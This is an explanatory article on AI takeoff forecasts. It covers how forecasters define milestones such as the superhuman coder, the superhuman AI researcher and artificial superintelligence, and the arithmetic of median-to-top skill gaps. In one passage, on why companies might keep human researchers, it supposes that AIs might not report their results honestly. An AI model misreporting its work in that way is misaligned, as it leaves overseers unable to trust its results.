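# Milestones beyond the best human researchers in AI takeoff forecasts

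## Takeoff forecasts and why they need milestones above human level

In forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI), takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly matching human experts to far surpassing them. Forecasters try to estimate how long that period will last and how far AI will improve before progress slows. Most recent work focuses on AI research, because an AI that is good at it can help build a better successor. The forecasters describe the path as a series of milestones, from an AI that programs as well as the best human coder to one far better than any human at virtually every intellectual task.

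Writers have used "takeoff" to mean different periods. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used it for the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Davidson used it for an earlier period, from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. A "three-year takeoff" in Davidson's sense therefore ends at about the point where a takeoff in Bostrom's sense begins.

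### Hardware, software and the feedback loop

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, divides AI progress into hardware and software. Hardware is the amount of computing power ("compute") that developers use, and software is the algorithms and data that turn it into capable systems.

AI could speed up work on both chip design and training algorithms, but better algorithms would take effect much sooner. A better algorithm works immediately on every chip a company already owns, while a better chip design has no effect until a factory makes the chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, cites a sample of 635 chip-factory projects that took 1.6 to 2.2 years, depending on the region, to get from construction to production.

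This is why forecasters single out the software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates because AI improves its own software, with little or no added compute. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in a report for the research organisation Forethought, argue that such progress could be especially rapid because physical manufacturing would not limit it. In this loop, a company sets many copies of its best AI to work on AI research. The copies find a training method that gets more out of the same chips, the company uses it to train a better AI, and that AI does the next round of research faster.

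AIs can take over the research that improves AI without causing an intelligence explosion, because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Lifland gave the extreme case of an AI that would speed up today's research a millionfold but would still make very little progress if software were already close to the limits of efficiency. Progress accelerates only if the AIs doing the research improve faster than the remaining problems get harder. For example, it accelerates if successive doublings of capability take 12 months, then 9, then under 7, but if they take 12 months, then 15, then 19, it slows down even though AIs do all the research and every generation is better than the one before.

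### Effective compute

Forecasters usually measure software progress by converting it into compute. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software. In Davidson's illustration, one training operation with 2025 software may do as much as ten with 2020 software.

Suppose a company trained a model with 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 2020 and another with 10<sup>26</sup> in 2025, and its software became 10 times as efficient over that period. Its physical compute grew by a factor of 100, and its effective compute grew by a factor of 1,000. With 2020 methods, the company would have needed 10<sup>27</sup> operations to match the 2025 model. Forecasters count this kind of growth in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. OOMs can be added, so two from hardware and one from software make three.

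*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's paper on its model of AI and the economy, cites studies from 2020 to 2024 that found the compute needed to reach a fixed benchmark score halved roughly every 9 to 16 months. At that pace, one OOM of software progress takes 2.5 to 4.5 years.

The unit is cruder than it looks, because the size of a software improvement depends on what one measures. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) used other researchers' published results to work out how much extra training compute various techniques were worth. A technique has a "compute-equivalent gain" of 5 if it improves a model's score as much as five times the training compute would have. InstructGPT, a method that trains a language model on human demonstrations and preferences, had a gain above 3,900 (more than three and a half OOMs) for following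 instructions and zero on many standard language tests.

Epoch AI's economists and engineers concede a related limitation of their own model, which is that it uses a single number that does not distinguish between two kinds of progress. Some techniques let AI do familiar tasks more efficiently without adding new ones, while a new architecture may open up new tasks but barely improve efficiency on the old ones. They use the number anyway because few other quantities predict AI progress as well. That seems a reasonable defence for tracking the recent past, but a weaker one for forecasting systems unlike any that exist.

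### Running experiments and choosing them

AI research proceeds largely by experiment. Kokotajlo and Lifland divide this work into implementing experiments (coding, running and monitoring them) and selecting them (coming up with ideas, deciding which ones to run with scarce compute and interpreting the results). Research taste is skill at selecting experiments, including choosing overall research directions.

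The forecasters expect AI to master writing code before it masters choosing experiments. Developers have plenty of code to train AI on, and they can check whether a program works much more easily than whether an experiment was a good idea. There would then be a stage when AIs write the code while human scientists decide what to try.

Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that an AI at their first milestone would speed up coding about a hundredfold. Research as a whole would speed up far less, because experiments would still take time to run and people would still have to discuss the results. Even if coding took up 90% of a project's time, doing it instantly would only make the project ten times as fast. Lifland recalled in the interview that the gain from unlimited coding is roughly fifteenfold in the group's newer model.

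Better research taste partly avoids this bottleneck because it makes each experiment more valuable. In Lifland's definition, a company with five times better research taste gets five times as much value from the same experiment compute. The supply of chips hardly grows during a software intelligence explosion, so Lifland expects a very fast explosion to come mostly from improving taste. Taste has limits too, but Lifland expects coding to hit a bottleneck sooner.

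### Standard deviations and lognormal distributions

Much of the arithmetic in these forecasts concerns how far apart people are in skill and how uncertain a duration is.

A standard deviation measures how widely a group spreads around its average. If a skill follows a bell curve, about two-thirds of people lie within one standard deviation of the average. Someone two standard deviations above average outperforms about 98% of the group, and someone three above outperforms all but about one person in 740. A forecaster can extend the scale and place an AI ten standard deviations above the average researcher, but that number no longer describes a rank among people, since no group of humans is large enough to contain such a person. It gives only a distance from the average, and what that distance means depends on what one assumes about skill beyond the human range.

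Forecasters often model durations with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. It suits guesses that are likely to be wrong by some factor, and it rules out negative times. Kokotajlo and Lifland used one to estimate how long human researchers would need to get from the first milestone to the next without AI help or more compute. They gave a 15% chance that the step would take no time, because the first system might already have the required skills. Otherwise, their median was 4 years, with an 80% chance that the step would take between 1.5 and 10 years.

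That range extends 2.5 years below the median of 4 years and 6 years above it, but each bound differs from the median by a factor of roughly two and a half. One standard deviation in this distribution is also a factor, about 2.1, so around two-thirds of the probability lies between 1.9 and 8.4 years. The long upper tail raises the average to about 5.3 years, so two forecasters with identical beliefs could seem to disagree if one quoted the average and the other the median.

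### From "human level" to milestones beyond it

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine surpassing humans at every intellectual activity could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Later writers disagreed about how fast this would happen. *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, whose members include Kokotajlo and Lifland, gives two main examples. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* argued for a fast takeoff, and Paul Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* argued for a slow one. By "slow", Christiano meant that world output would double over four years before it first doubled within a single year, which would still be far faster than any growth on record.

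Davidson's 2023 report turned the argument into a calculation by estimating a distance in effective compute and dividing it by the speed at which developers cross it. Davidson's most important guess was the distance from automating 20% of cognitive tasks to automating all of them. The best estimate was 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs), with a plausible range of 1 to 8. In a simple version without AI help, effective compute in the largest training run grew by about 0.5 OOMs a year, so this took 8 years. In a fuller simulation, adding bottlenecks lengthened the time to about 12 years, and then letting AI automate more and more of the research and the economy shortened it to about 5. Davidson also ran the simulation many times with inputs drawn at random from their plausible ranges. The median across these runs was about 3 years, with a tenth of the runs under 0.8 years and a tenth above 12.5.

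*GATE* followed in March 2025 with a more detailed treatment of investment and economic growth. Its equation for software progress is typical of such models:

$$\frac{\dot S}{S} = \theta\, S^{-\phi}\, I^{\lambda}$$

The left side is the growth rate of software efficiency $S$, and $I$ is spending on software research. The exponent $\lambda$ sets how much extra spending helps. A positive $\phi$ means progress gets harder as software improves, and $\theta$ scales the result to fit observed growth. Epoch AI advises against reading the output as precise prediction. There is some reason for this caution, since on the default settings 20% of world output goes to AI development immediately.

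Full automation is the endpoint in both models. *GATE* defines capability as the share of economically useful tasks that AI can automate, so once that share reaches 100%, a larger training run cannot increase capability any further. The paper leaves better predictions about growth after full automation to future work. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, thought this omission was fatal for questions about takeoff, calling the assumptions "effectively equivalent to ignoring superhuman performance".

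Davidson guessed that superintelligence would probably arrive within a year of full automation. Software efficiency was already doubling about once a year, and human-level AI would multiply the research effort more than tenfold. Taken at face value, a tenfold speedup means ten doublings in a year, or about 3 orders of magnitude, though diminishing returns would reduce that. The framework has no scale for checking whether 3 orders of magnitude is enough to turn an AI that matches professionals into one that "very significantly surpasses" them.

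Even a forecast of 6 OOMs of software progress after AI takes over AI research does not establish how capable the resulting AI would be. Six OOMs is 15 to 27 years of progress at the historical pace *GATE* cites. A company could then train an existing model with a millionth of the compute, or use its chips to train a model that would once have needed a million times as many. That model might be slightly better than the best human researchers or as far beyond them as they are beyond a beginner, and the consequences would be very different. Greenblatt addresses this problem in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, which examines what further scaling and better algorithms yield once AIs match top humans.

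"Human level" is also an imprecise endpoint, because AI does not acquire skills in the same order or proportions as people. Lifland expects that by the time an AI can fully replace a human coder, it will probably be much better than humans at most of the tasks involved. Two systems could both qualify as human-level but differ enormously in how much they could contribute to a research project.

The April 2025 forecast by Kokotajlo and Lifland dealt with this by setting explicit milestones beyond the point where the earlier models ended: the superhuman coder, the superhuman AI researcher, the superintelligent AI researcher and artificial superintelligence. They defined the levels above human ability by comparison with the differences among human professionals. For each step, they estimated how long humans alone would need and how much AI would speed them up. Their median for the whole path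 was about a year, with very wide error margins, and they later added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model kept the superhuman AI researcher and the milestones beyond it but used a new method centred on research taste. The group called the literature on what follows full automation of AI research even more nascent than the literature on when human-level AI will arrive.

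## How the milestones are defined

Kokotajlo and Lifland defined four milestones in April 2025. The AI Futures Project revised them that December and added two more, the automated coder and the top-expert-dominating AI. The table gives the April definition of the superhuman coder and the December definitions of the other five.

| Milestone | Work it covers | Standard the AI must meet | Compute, speed and copies |
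|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (SC) | Coding in AI research | The company's best coder | 30 times as many agents as human researchers, each finishing tasks 30 times faster, on 5% of the company's compute |
| Automated coder (AC) | All of an AI company's coding | The company's human coders working without AI | 5% of the company's compute |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | All of AI research | A staff in which everyone has the top researcher's taste | 1% of the company's compute, plus the AC's 5% for coding |
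| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | All of AI research | Twice as far above the top researcher as the top researcher is above the median | Same as SAR |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | Virtually all cognitive tasks | Top human experts | Any 10% of US remote jobs on half the country's AI compute |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Virtually all cognitive tasks | Twice as far above the best humans as they are above the median professional | A large technology company's resources and three months to prepare |

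### The two coding milestones

A superhuman coder must be skilled, fast and efficient enough to run in large numbers. With 5% of its compute, the company must be able to run 30 times as many agents (AIs that carry out tasks on their own) as it has human researchers. Each agent must on average finish coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best coder. For example, a company with 1,000 researchers would need to run 30,000 agents on 5% of its compute, and an agent would need to finish a job in two hours that takes the best coder 60.

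The speed requirement applies to the time taken to finish a task, so an agent that thinks only ten times as fast as a person still qualifies if it takes fewer wrong turns and finishes in a thirtieth of the time. The agents must also match other top coders in those coders' own specialities, since no single person is best at everything. The definition covers implementing experiments, but not thinking of them or deciding which to run.

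The automated coder is a weaker milestone. It is defined by comparing two versions of a present-day AI company, one with only AI coders and one with only human coders. An AI qualifies if the company with AI coders goes as fast as the other and those coders use no more than 5% of its compute. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) restates the milestone as the point at which the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

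Any SC is also an AC, because a company loses nothing by replacing its coders with many more that are better and faster. But an AC may be much less capable than an SC, since it only has to match an ordinary human staff.

A simple model from Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gives some idea of how much this matters for a forecast date. It tracks coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers, and assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady pace. Kokotajlo's median guesses were an uplift of 2 in August 2026 and a doubling time of five months. The number of months until uplift reaches some level $U$ is then

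$$t = 5 \log_2 (U - 1)$$

Kokotajlo guessed that an AC corresponds to an uplift of 20, which gives 21 months, or May 2028. In the group's full model, the uplift is 32 in the median case, which would add three or four months. For an SC, Kokotajlo and Lifland's hundredfold coding speedup means $U = 100$, which gives 33 months, or May 2029. The 20 and the 100 come from different exercises, so the exact difference means little. But using the SC instead of the AC moves the date about a year later with the same assumed pace of progress.

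### Three versions of the superhuman AI researcher

The superhuman AI researcher is the milestone at which AI research can run without people. The forecasters have used the same name since April 2025 but have described the test for reaching it in three ways.

The April 2025 definition extended the SC's test to the whole job of an AI researcher. Using 5% of its compute, the company had to be able to run 30 times as many agents as it had human staff, each doing the work of the best human AI researcher 30 times faster. On a naive count, that is 900 times the labour of the human staff, all at the level of the best researcher. The agents also had to cover the specialities of other top researchers.

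The December version dropped both multiples of 30 and separated research taste from coding. Using 1% of a present-day company's compute, the AI had to supply as much research taste as the company would have if all its researchers were as skilled as its best. It also had to qualify as an automated coder using 5% of the compute. Coding gets the bigger budget because companies currently spend more human labour on coding than on thinking up and selecting experiments. The AI Futures Project summarises this milestone as an AI that makes "all human researchers obsolete".

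*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) describes SAR as roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI ones than have a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI.

The April version is by far the hardest to meet. An AI that did the best researcher's job at human speed, in numbers no larger than the existing staff, would meet the December definition but not the April one.

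How the December and November versions compare is less clear. The November test is somewhat harder in that it compares the AI with the best researchers in the world, while in December it only had to match the best at one company. But a company choosing between two research teams would care about everything they produced, so AIs with slightly worse taste could win by working faster and in greater numbers. AIs have their largest advantage in speed and numbers, so the November wording, taken literally, is probably the easiest of the three.

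Lifland and colleagues may not have meant it that literally, since they offered it as a rough description. One of their main calculations also used runs of the existing model, which presumably still applies the December test.

A company's preferences also depend on more than skill. It might keep its human researchers because it doesn't trust the AIs to report their results honestly. Similarly, Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, suggested in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that, for the automated coder, AIs' "epistemics and alignment" (roughly, how well they judge what is true and whether they pursue the goals people intended) might improve more slowly than their technical skill and become the bottleneck.

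These changes make old and new forecasts hard to compare. In April 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland's median date for SAR was July 2027, assuming an SC arrived in March 2027. In November 2026, all the forecasters behind the update expected SAR in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. The dates are similar, but the AI now expected in 2027 could be much slower and less numerous than the one described in 2025, so the newer forecast could come true while the older one fails.

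Lifland and colleagues say they moved their dates in November mainly because of an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, of how much AI was already speeding up progress at the AI company Anthropic. They did not give the looser definition as the reason. Only three months before the change, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

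Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collects definitions from dozens of publications and finds that most terms never spread beyond the publication that coined them. SAR is one of the exceptions, but its versions are easy to mix up. Cunningham gives the wording with the multiples of 30 as the December 2025 definition, although a footnote to the December post drops the multiples.

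### Other markers of full automation

Other forecasters define full automation by how much progress would slow if a company lost almost all its human researchers. In a footnote to the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt counts AI research as fully automated if removing all but a tiny number of them, say five or ten, would slow progress by less than 5% after a short time to adapt. Greenblatt keeps a few people because the AIs might not have taken over some small task that a handful of humans can easily handle, and removing everyone could then halt a project that AIs were otherwise running well.

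Ajeya Cotra, who writes the blog Planned Obsolescence, had used a looser test. It would be met if the leading company fired its entire technical staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks slowed by less than 25%. Cotra calls the threshold "pretty arbitrary" and warns that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition "can easily double or triple" their median forecast.

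Cotra proposes three milestones on the way to automating any sector, instead of a single threshold. AIs reach adequacy when they can make some progress without humans, however slowly. They reach parity when losing the AIs would slow the work more than losing the humans would. They reach supremacy when the work would go faster without humans.

The automated coder milestone is essentially parity in coding, and the November description of SAR is parity with the world's best people in AI research. Greenblatt's 5% and Cotra's 25% both lie somewhere between parity and supremacy, and an AI can reach parity long before it meets either. Suppose a company's human researchers would make 1 unit of progress a month without AI, a team of the world's best would make 3, and the company's AIs would make 4 on their own. The company's researchers and AIs together would make 10, because each group is good at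 things the other does badly. The company would rather have the AIs alone than the world's best humans alone, so it has an SAR in the November sense, but firing its researchers would cut progress by 60%, from 10 units a month to 4.

Greenblatt equates SAR in the *AI 2027* scenario with full automation. This is reasonable under the April definition, because a human staff could hardly add much to AI labour equal to 900 times its own, all at the level of its best member, but it is much less safe under the November definition. In April 2026 Cotra expected AI research to take up to a year to get from parity to supremacy, which gives a rough idea of how far apart the two milestones might be.

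In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) start their forecast from a milestone called ASARA ("AI Systems for AI R&D Automation"). The original definition, which Cunningham reproduces, was AI that could substitute for any remote research and development worker at a leading AI company. Under Davidson and Houlden's more specific definition, a company has ASARA when it can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs that each think 30 times as fast as a human.

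ASARA is a weaker milestone than it sounds because "equally capable" only requires each researcher's replacements to be as good as that researcher. A company with 1,000 researchers would get 30,000 AIs whose average ability matched the average of its staff. Under the April definition of SAR, every agent would match the best. Davidson and Houlden blur this difference by describing their starting point as systems that match top human experts, though a footnote explains that ASARA is slightly below that level.

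They consider ASARA roughly equivalent to the superhuman coder, though the superhuman coder is better at coding and perhaps a bit worse at coming up with ideas. ASARA is much faster than the December SAR and has many more copies, but it has less taste, so AI could reach either milestone first.

Thomas Kwa used yet another marker, 99% automation of AI research, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). Kwa's model treats the automated share of research tasks, $f$, as a smooth function of effective compute:

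$$\frac{f}{1-f} = \left(\frac{E}{E_{\text{half}}}\right)^{v}$$

Here $E$ is effective compute, $E_{\text{half}}$ is the level at which AI can do half the tasks, and $v$ sets how quickly automation rises. The share of tasks automated approaches 100% but never reaches it, so Kwa has to choose a cut-off for full automation.

The choice of cut-off makes a large difference. Raising it from 99% to 99.9% multiplies the left side by about ten, which takes another $1/v$ OOMs of effective compute. Kwa guessed that $1/v$ is between 1.5 and 4.2. Developers would cover that extra distance far faster than they could today, because AI would by then be greatly speeding up research.

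The AI Futures Model avoids the problem because its curve for coding automation levels off at 105% by default, so it crosses 100% at a definite point. Kwa considers the 105% figure "somewhat arbitrary", and it is, but using a curve that never reaches 100% also means assuming that humans will always be needed for some of the work. Kwa chose such a curve to be conservative.

### Milestones above the best humans

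A superintelligent AI researcher leads the company's top researcher by twice as much as the top researcher leads the median one. Kokotajlo and Lifland measured these leads in doublings of skill, and the AI Futures Project later switched to standard deviations. The two methods agree only if skill follows a lognormal distribution. As with SAR, the December version does not require 30 times the speed and copies. It keeps SAR's limits on compute, and the AI must still qualify as an automated coder.

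The April forecast went straight from SIAR to superintelligence in every field. The December model added TED-AI between them, an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Formally, if the AI were dropped into the present day with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it must be able to fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States. It doesn't have to automate them all at the same time, because there might not be enough chips to run that many copies. It is enough if the AI can do any 10% of them on half of the country's AI-relevant compute.

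The summary and the formal test do not quite match. The summary requires the skill of top experts, but an AI could pass the test by doing most remote jobs as well as the people who hold them now, few of whom are top experts. Lifland and colleagues later describe TED-AI in one place as AI that can automate all white-collar work and in another as AI that is better than top experts at virtually all tasks. In the August update, the forecasters also used "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), a term other people define in many ways, to mean TED-AI.

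To count as artificial superintelligence, an AI must outperform the best human at the same 95% of remote jobs by twice as much as the best human outperforms the median professional. In April 2025, the definition covered "every cognitive task", so a single exception would have kept an AI from qualifying.

The December definition also redefines the median professional as the person who would be in the middle if everyone who took the SAT, the American college admissions test, had trained for the profession. Without this adjustment, the milestone's difficulty would depend on how selective each profession is. In a small field that admits only exceptional people, the median practitioner is close to the best, so a lead of twice the gap between them would be modest.

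### Which milestones have to come first

Some of the order of the milestones follows from their definitions. An SAR has to be an automated coder, so AC cannot come after SAR. A SIAR meets every condition for an SAR, so SAR cannot come after SIAR. Leaving aside TED-AI's limit on compute, ASI cannot come before TED-AI, because an AI that far outperforms the best humans at 95% of remote jobs can also do those jobs.

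Milestones can also coincide. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought the first superhuman coder (SC) might already be a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), partly because people are bad at predicting which skills will be hard for AI. Another reason is that a great scientist might differ from a great engineer mainly in what they know, rather than in how well they plan or notice when they are stuck.

Kokotajlo and Lifland also pointed out that an SC could not come after an SAR, since coding is part of an AI researcher's job. This was true under the April 2025 definitions, which had the same speed and copy requirements for both milestones. It no longer follows, because the December definition requires an SAR to be an automated coder, not an SC. An AI could match the top researchers while running at human speed and reach the SC's thirtyfold speed later.

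The December definitions don't require the research milestones to come before the general ones. TED-AI has to cover 95% of remote jobs, and AI research could in principle be in the other 5%. TED-AI can also use far more compute than an SAR, which is limited to a few percent of one company's supply, so an AI that needs a lot of compute might qualify as TED-AI first. The definitions constrain the order of SIAR and TED-AI even less. An AI could be far better than any human at AI research but mediocre at litigation, or it could match the experts in nearly every job without greatly surpassing them in any.

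Forecasters expect AIs to master AI research before they master 95% of remote jobs, because a single field is a smaller task and because automating AI research would speed up progress on everything else. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra predicts that the AIs produced by automated AI research could learn new skills, including operating robots and making chips, from orders of magnitude less data than today's systems need. If that is right, general ability will largely be a product of automated research. The argument is plausible, but it depends on AIs being able to learn other professions without years of practice in them.

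The AI Futures Model does not test this argument, because it has equations for coding and research taste but none for law, medicine or management. It dates TED-AI by placing it a guessed number of median-to-top gaps above SAR in research skill. The AI Futures Project says the general milestones are "calculated very roughly". If other professions require data or experience that AI research does not provide, TED-AI could arrive well after the model's date. It could also arrive sooner if companies train their AIs heavily on office work from the start. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. This forecast is less secure than their forecast for SAR because it also depends on the guess about how research skill carries over to other work.

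## Measuring superhuman skill by the gap between median and top researchers

The superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) milestone is measured in median-to-top gaps. One gap is the difference in skill between the median researcher at an AI company and the best one. A SIAR is two gaps above the best researcher and therefore three above the median.

### From a gap to a multiple

Skill here means roughly the value of a researcher's labour, leaving aside limits on output that come from a shortage of compute. Suppose the median researcher's labour is worth 1 and the top researcher's is worth $k$. Kokotajlo and Lifland measure the gap on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal ratios. If $S$ is the skill of a SIAR, the definition requires

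$$\log S - \log k = 2\,(\log k - \log 1)$$

and therefore $S = k^3$. Dividing by $k$ gives the SIAR's lead over the top researcher, which is $k^2$. Each gap multiplies skill by $k$, so two gaps multiply it by $k$ twice.

If the top researcher is 3.25 times as good as the median one, a SIAR is about 10.6 times as good as the top researcher and 34 times as good as the median. If the ratio is 6.25, those figures become 39 and 244. The second ratio is less than twice the first, but the SIAR's lead over the top researcher is nearly four times as large, so any error in the ratio causes a proportionally larger error in the milestone.

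"Twice the gap" would mean much less on an ordinary scale. With a ratio of 3.25, the median researcher scores 1 and the top researcher 3.25, so twice the gap is 4.5. A SIAR would then score 7.75, only about 2.4 times as good as the top researcher. However large the ratio, a SIAR on this scale would be less than three times as good as the best human. Kokotajlo and Lifland rejected the ordinary scale because it fits the differences among AI researchers less well. But readers of the *AI 2027* story could easily assume it. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* quotes the story's description of Agent-5, a fictional AI in November 2027, as "twice as far beyond the best human genius" as that person is beyond an ordinary scientist at a leading AI company.

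The full April 2025 definition is also ambiguous. It puts a SIAR's lead over the top researcher at "2 doublings more" than the top researcher's lead over the median one, which could mean adding two doublings or multiplying the number of doublings by two. If the top researcher is 3.25 times as good as the median, that lead is 1.7 doublings. Adding two gives 3.7 doublings, which makes a SIAR 13 times as good as the top researcher, while multiplying by two gives 3.4 doublings, or 10.6 times. With a ratio of 6.25, adding gives 25 times and multiplying gives 39. Kokotajlo and Lifland evidently meant multiplication, since they explain in brackets that the difference is twice as great "in log space" and later square 3.25 to get about 10.

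In December 2025 the AI Futures Project restated the gap in standard deviations. It compares an AI with a hypothetical, unlimited pool of researchers from parallel Earths, where the same process produced each company's staff. It then uses a bell curve to convert the share of the pool that the AI outperforms into a number of standard deviations above the median. A SIAR must be three times as many standard deviations above the median as the top researcher is.

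The group's model puts the top researcher at the 99.9th percentile, or 3.1 standard deviations above the median, and a SIAR at 9.3 standard deviations above it. Only about one researcher in 10<sup>20</sup> would be that good, so finding one would take roughly 10<sup>17</sup> Earths, each with a company of 1,000 researchers. If skill follows a lognormal distribution, every standard deviation multiplies it by the same factor, so counting standard deviations gives the same answer as squaring the ratio.

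### The evidence for the ratio

Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland surveyed eight friends who worked, or had worked, as researchers or engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They asked how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best person than if everyone were as good as its median person. They had guessed 4 times beforehand. The median answer was 6.25 times overall and 3.25 times for research taste alone. They used 3.25 for progress beyond the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), when they expected engineering to be less of a bottleneck.

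The question is about the speed of a whole company's research, which depends on compute as well as people, whereas the definition is based on the value of labour. If compute limits the speedup from better researchers, the true gap in labour value is larger than the answers suggest. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that measuring labour directly would give roughly the same result.

They estimated that raising a company's actual, mixed staff to the level of its best member would give a 2.5-fold gain, which is half of the overall 6.25-fold gain on a log scale. Their 90% range for that factor was wide, from 1.25 to 5. If all the uncertainty lies in the size of the gap, the full ratio could be anywhere from 1.6 to 25, and a SIAR could be 2.4 to 625 times as good as the top researcher.

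For the December 2025 model, Lifland used a median estimate of 3.7 for the ratio in research taste. In August 2026 Lifland raised it to 4, influenced by a forthcoming evaluation of research taste from P-Zero Research. Halstead, giving estimates for the first time, chose 4.35, and Kokotajlo stayed at 4. The table shows what each ratio implies under the three readings.

| Top-to-median ratio | Origin | SIAR's lead over the top researcher (intended reading) | Lead if "2 doublings more" is literal | Lead on an ordinary scale |
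|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.25 | Survey of eight, research taste | 10.6 times | 13 times | 2.4 times |
| 3.7 | Lifland, December 2025 | 13.7 times | 14.8 times | 2.5 times |
| 4 | Lifland and Kokotajlo, August 2026 | 16 times | 16 times | 2.5 times |
| 4.35 | Halstead, August 2026 | 18.9 times | 17.4 times | 2.5 times |
| 6.25 | Survey of eight, all skills | 39 times | 25 times | 2.7 times |

The first two readings happen to agree exactly at a ratio of 4, so the ambiguity in the original wording now makes little practical difference.

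The forecasters also used answers from twelve people to test whether taste rises by the same factor with each standard deviation. Someone at the 90th percentile is 1.3 standard deviations above the median. If the best person in a company of 1,000 is 3.7 times as good as the median and the rise is even, the person at the 90th percentile should be about 1.7 times as good as the median, and the best person about 2.2 times as good as that. The forecasters compared the increase per standard deviation from the 90th percentile to the top with the increase per standard deviation from the median to the top, so an even rise gives a ratio of 1. The median result was 1.01 assuming a company of 1,000 researchers, and 0.95 assuming 100.

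This gives some support to the lognormal curve within the human range, though the forecasters advise treating the evidence with great caution. Both surveys collected impressions of colleagues, not measurements of their work.

Kokotajlo and Lifland also cite differences in salary, but Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) gives a reason to discount them. Star researchers at leading AI companies earn more than ten times as much as most of their colleagues, but a small difference in ability can produce a large difference in pay. The economist Sherwin Rosen called this the superstar effect, which occurs when one person's work reaches a huge market and hiring more people does not make up for lower quality. AI research meets both conditions, since one improvement to a model can reach almost a billion users and companies can run only a limited number of experiments.

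In Epoch AI's illustration, a company can run ten large experiments at once. A star researcher gets insights from three of them, and a very good researcher gets insights from two. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much, because they get the same two insights. So the company might pay the star an enormous premium for being only 1.5 times as good. If 1.5 were also the ratio between the top and median researchers, a SIAR would need to be only 2.25 times as good as the best human.

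Epoch AI adds that top researchers may be highly paid because they manage teams or know trade secrets that competitors lack. Salaries are therefore poor evidence for the size of the skill gap, though this doesn't show that the gap is small. Without better evidence, the ratio is based largely on the impressions of a few insiders.

### Which people to compare

The size of the gap also depends on which researchers are compared. SIAR uses one company's research staff, so the company's hiring and firing affect the milestone.

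In a company of 1,000 where researchers' skill is lognormal and the best researcher is 3.25 times as good as the median, a SIAR has to be 10.6 times as good as the best researcher. If the company lays off the weaker half, the best researcher stays the same, but the new median is the old 75th percentile. The top-to-median ratio falls to 2.5, and a SIAR has to be only 6.3 times as good as the best researcher, so the AI gets closer to the milestone without improving. The milestone also depends on the company's size. A company of 10,000 drawing on the same pool of talent would probably have a better top researcher, about 4.1 times as good as the median, and a SIAR would have to be 17 times as good as that person.

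The December definition uses a present-day company for comparison, so the target doesn't move as companies automate their work and lay people off. The target would still differ between two present-day companies with different hiring standards.

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is measured against the whole profession. Leading AI companies hire selectively, so the profession's median researcher is well below theirs, and the gap between median and best is wider. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed, as a rough guide, that a company's worst researcher is as far below its median as its best is above. They guessed that the median machine-learning professional is a bit better than that worst researcher, which makes the profession's gap a little less than two company gaps. An ASI would have to exceed the best human by twice the profession's gap, or a little less than four company gaps. If each company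 gap is a 3.25-fold difference in skill, an ASI would have to be just under 112 times as good at AI research as the best human.

They also pointed out that the assumption may fail because companies try to hire only people above some cutoff, and salaries suggest that the weakest researchers are much closer to the median than the best ones are. They ignored the cutoff for lack of time, but it could change the target a lot. If the median professional is only 1.5 times worse than the company's median researcher, an ASI has to be 24 times as good as the best human.

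Elsewhere in the same forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that the median researcher at a leading company has at least 3 and possibly 10 times the research taste of the median AI researcher worldwide. Those figures imply factors of 95 and roughly 1,060. The December definition's SAT-based median probably widens the gap, because it removes the effect of people choosing work they are good at.

An ASI must also have this lead in other fields. Kokotajlo and Lifland allowed one company gap for this, about half the distance from SAR to SIAR, because they expected much of an AI's research skill to transfer. Tadepalli (2026) reports in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that sceptics expect the main obstacle to be collecting data in other fields, and finds a bottleneck of this general kind plausible. If the sceptics are right, gaps in research skill don't measure the remaining distance.

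### Room above the best humans

A SIAR is possible only if AI can improve far enough beyond the best human. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that an AI at the limits of intelligence would be at least 1,000 times better than top humans at selecting experiments. If the gap between median and top researchers is a factor of 3.25, a factor of 1,000 equals nearly six of these gaps, and a SIAR needs two.

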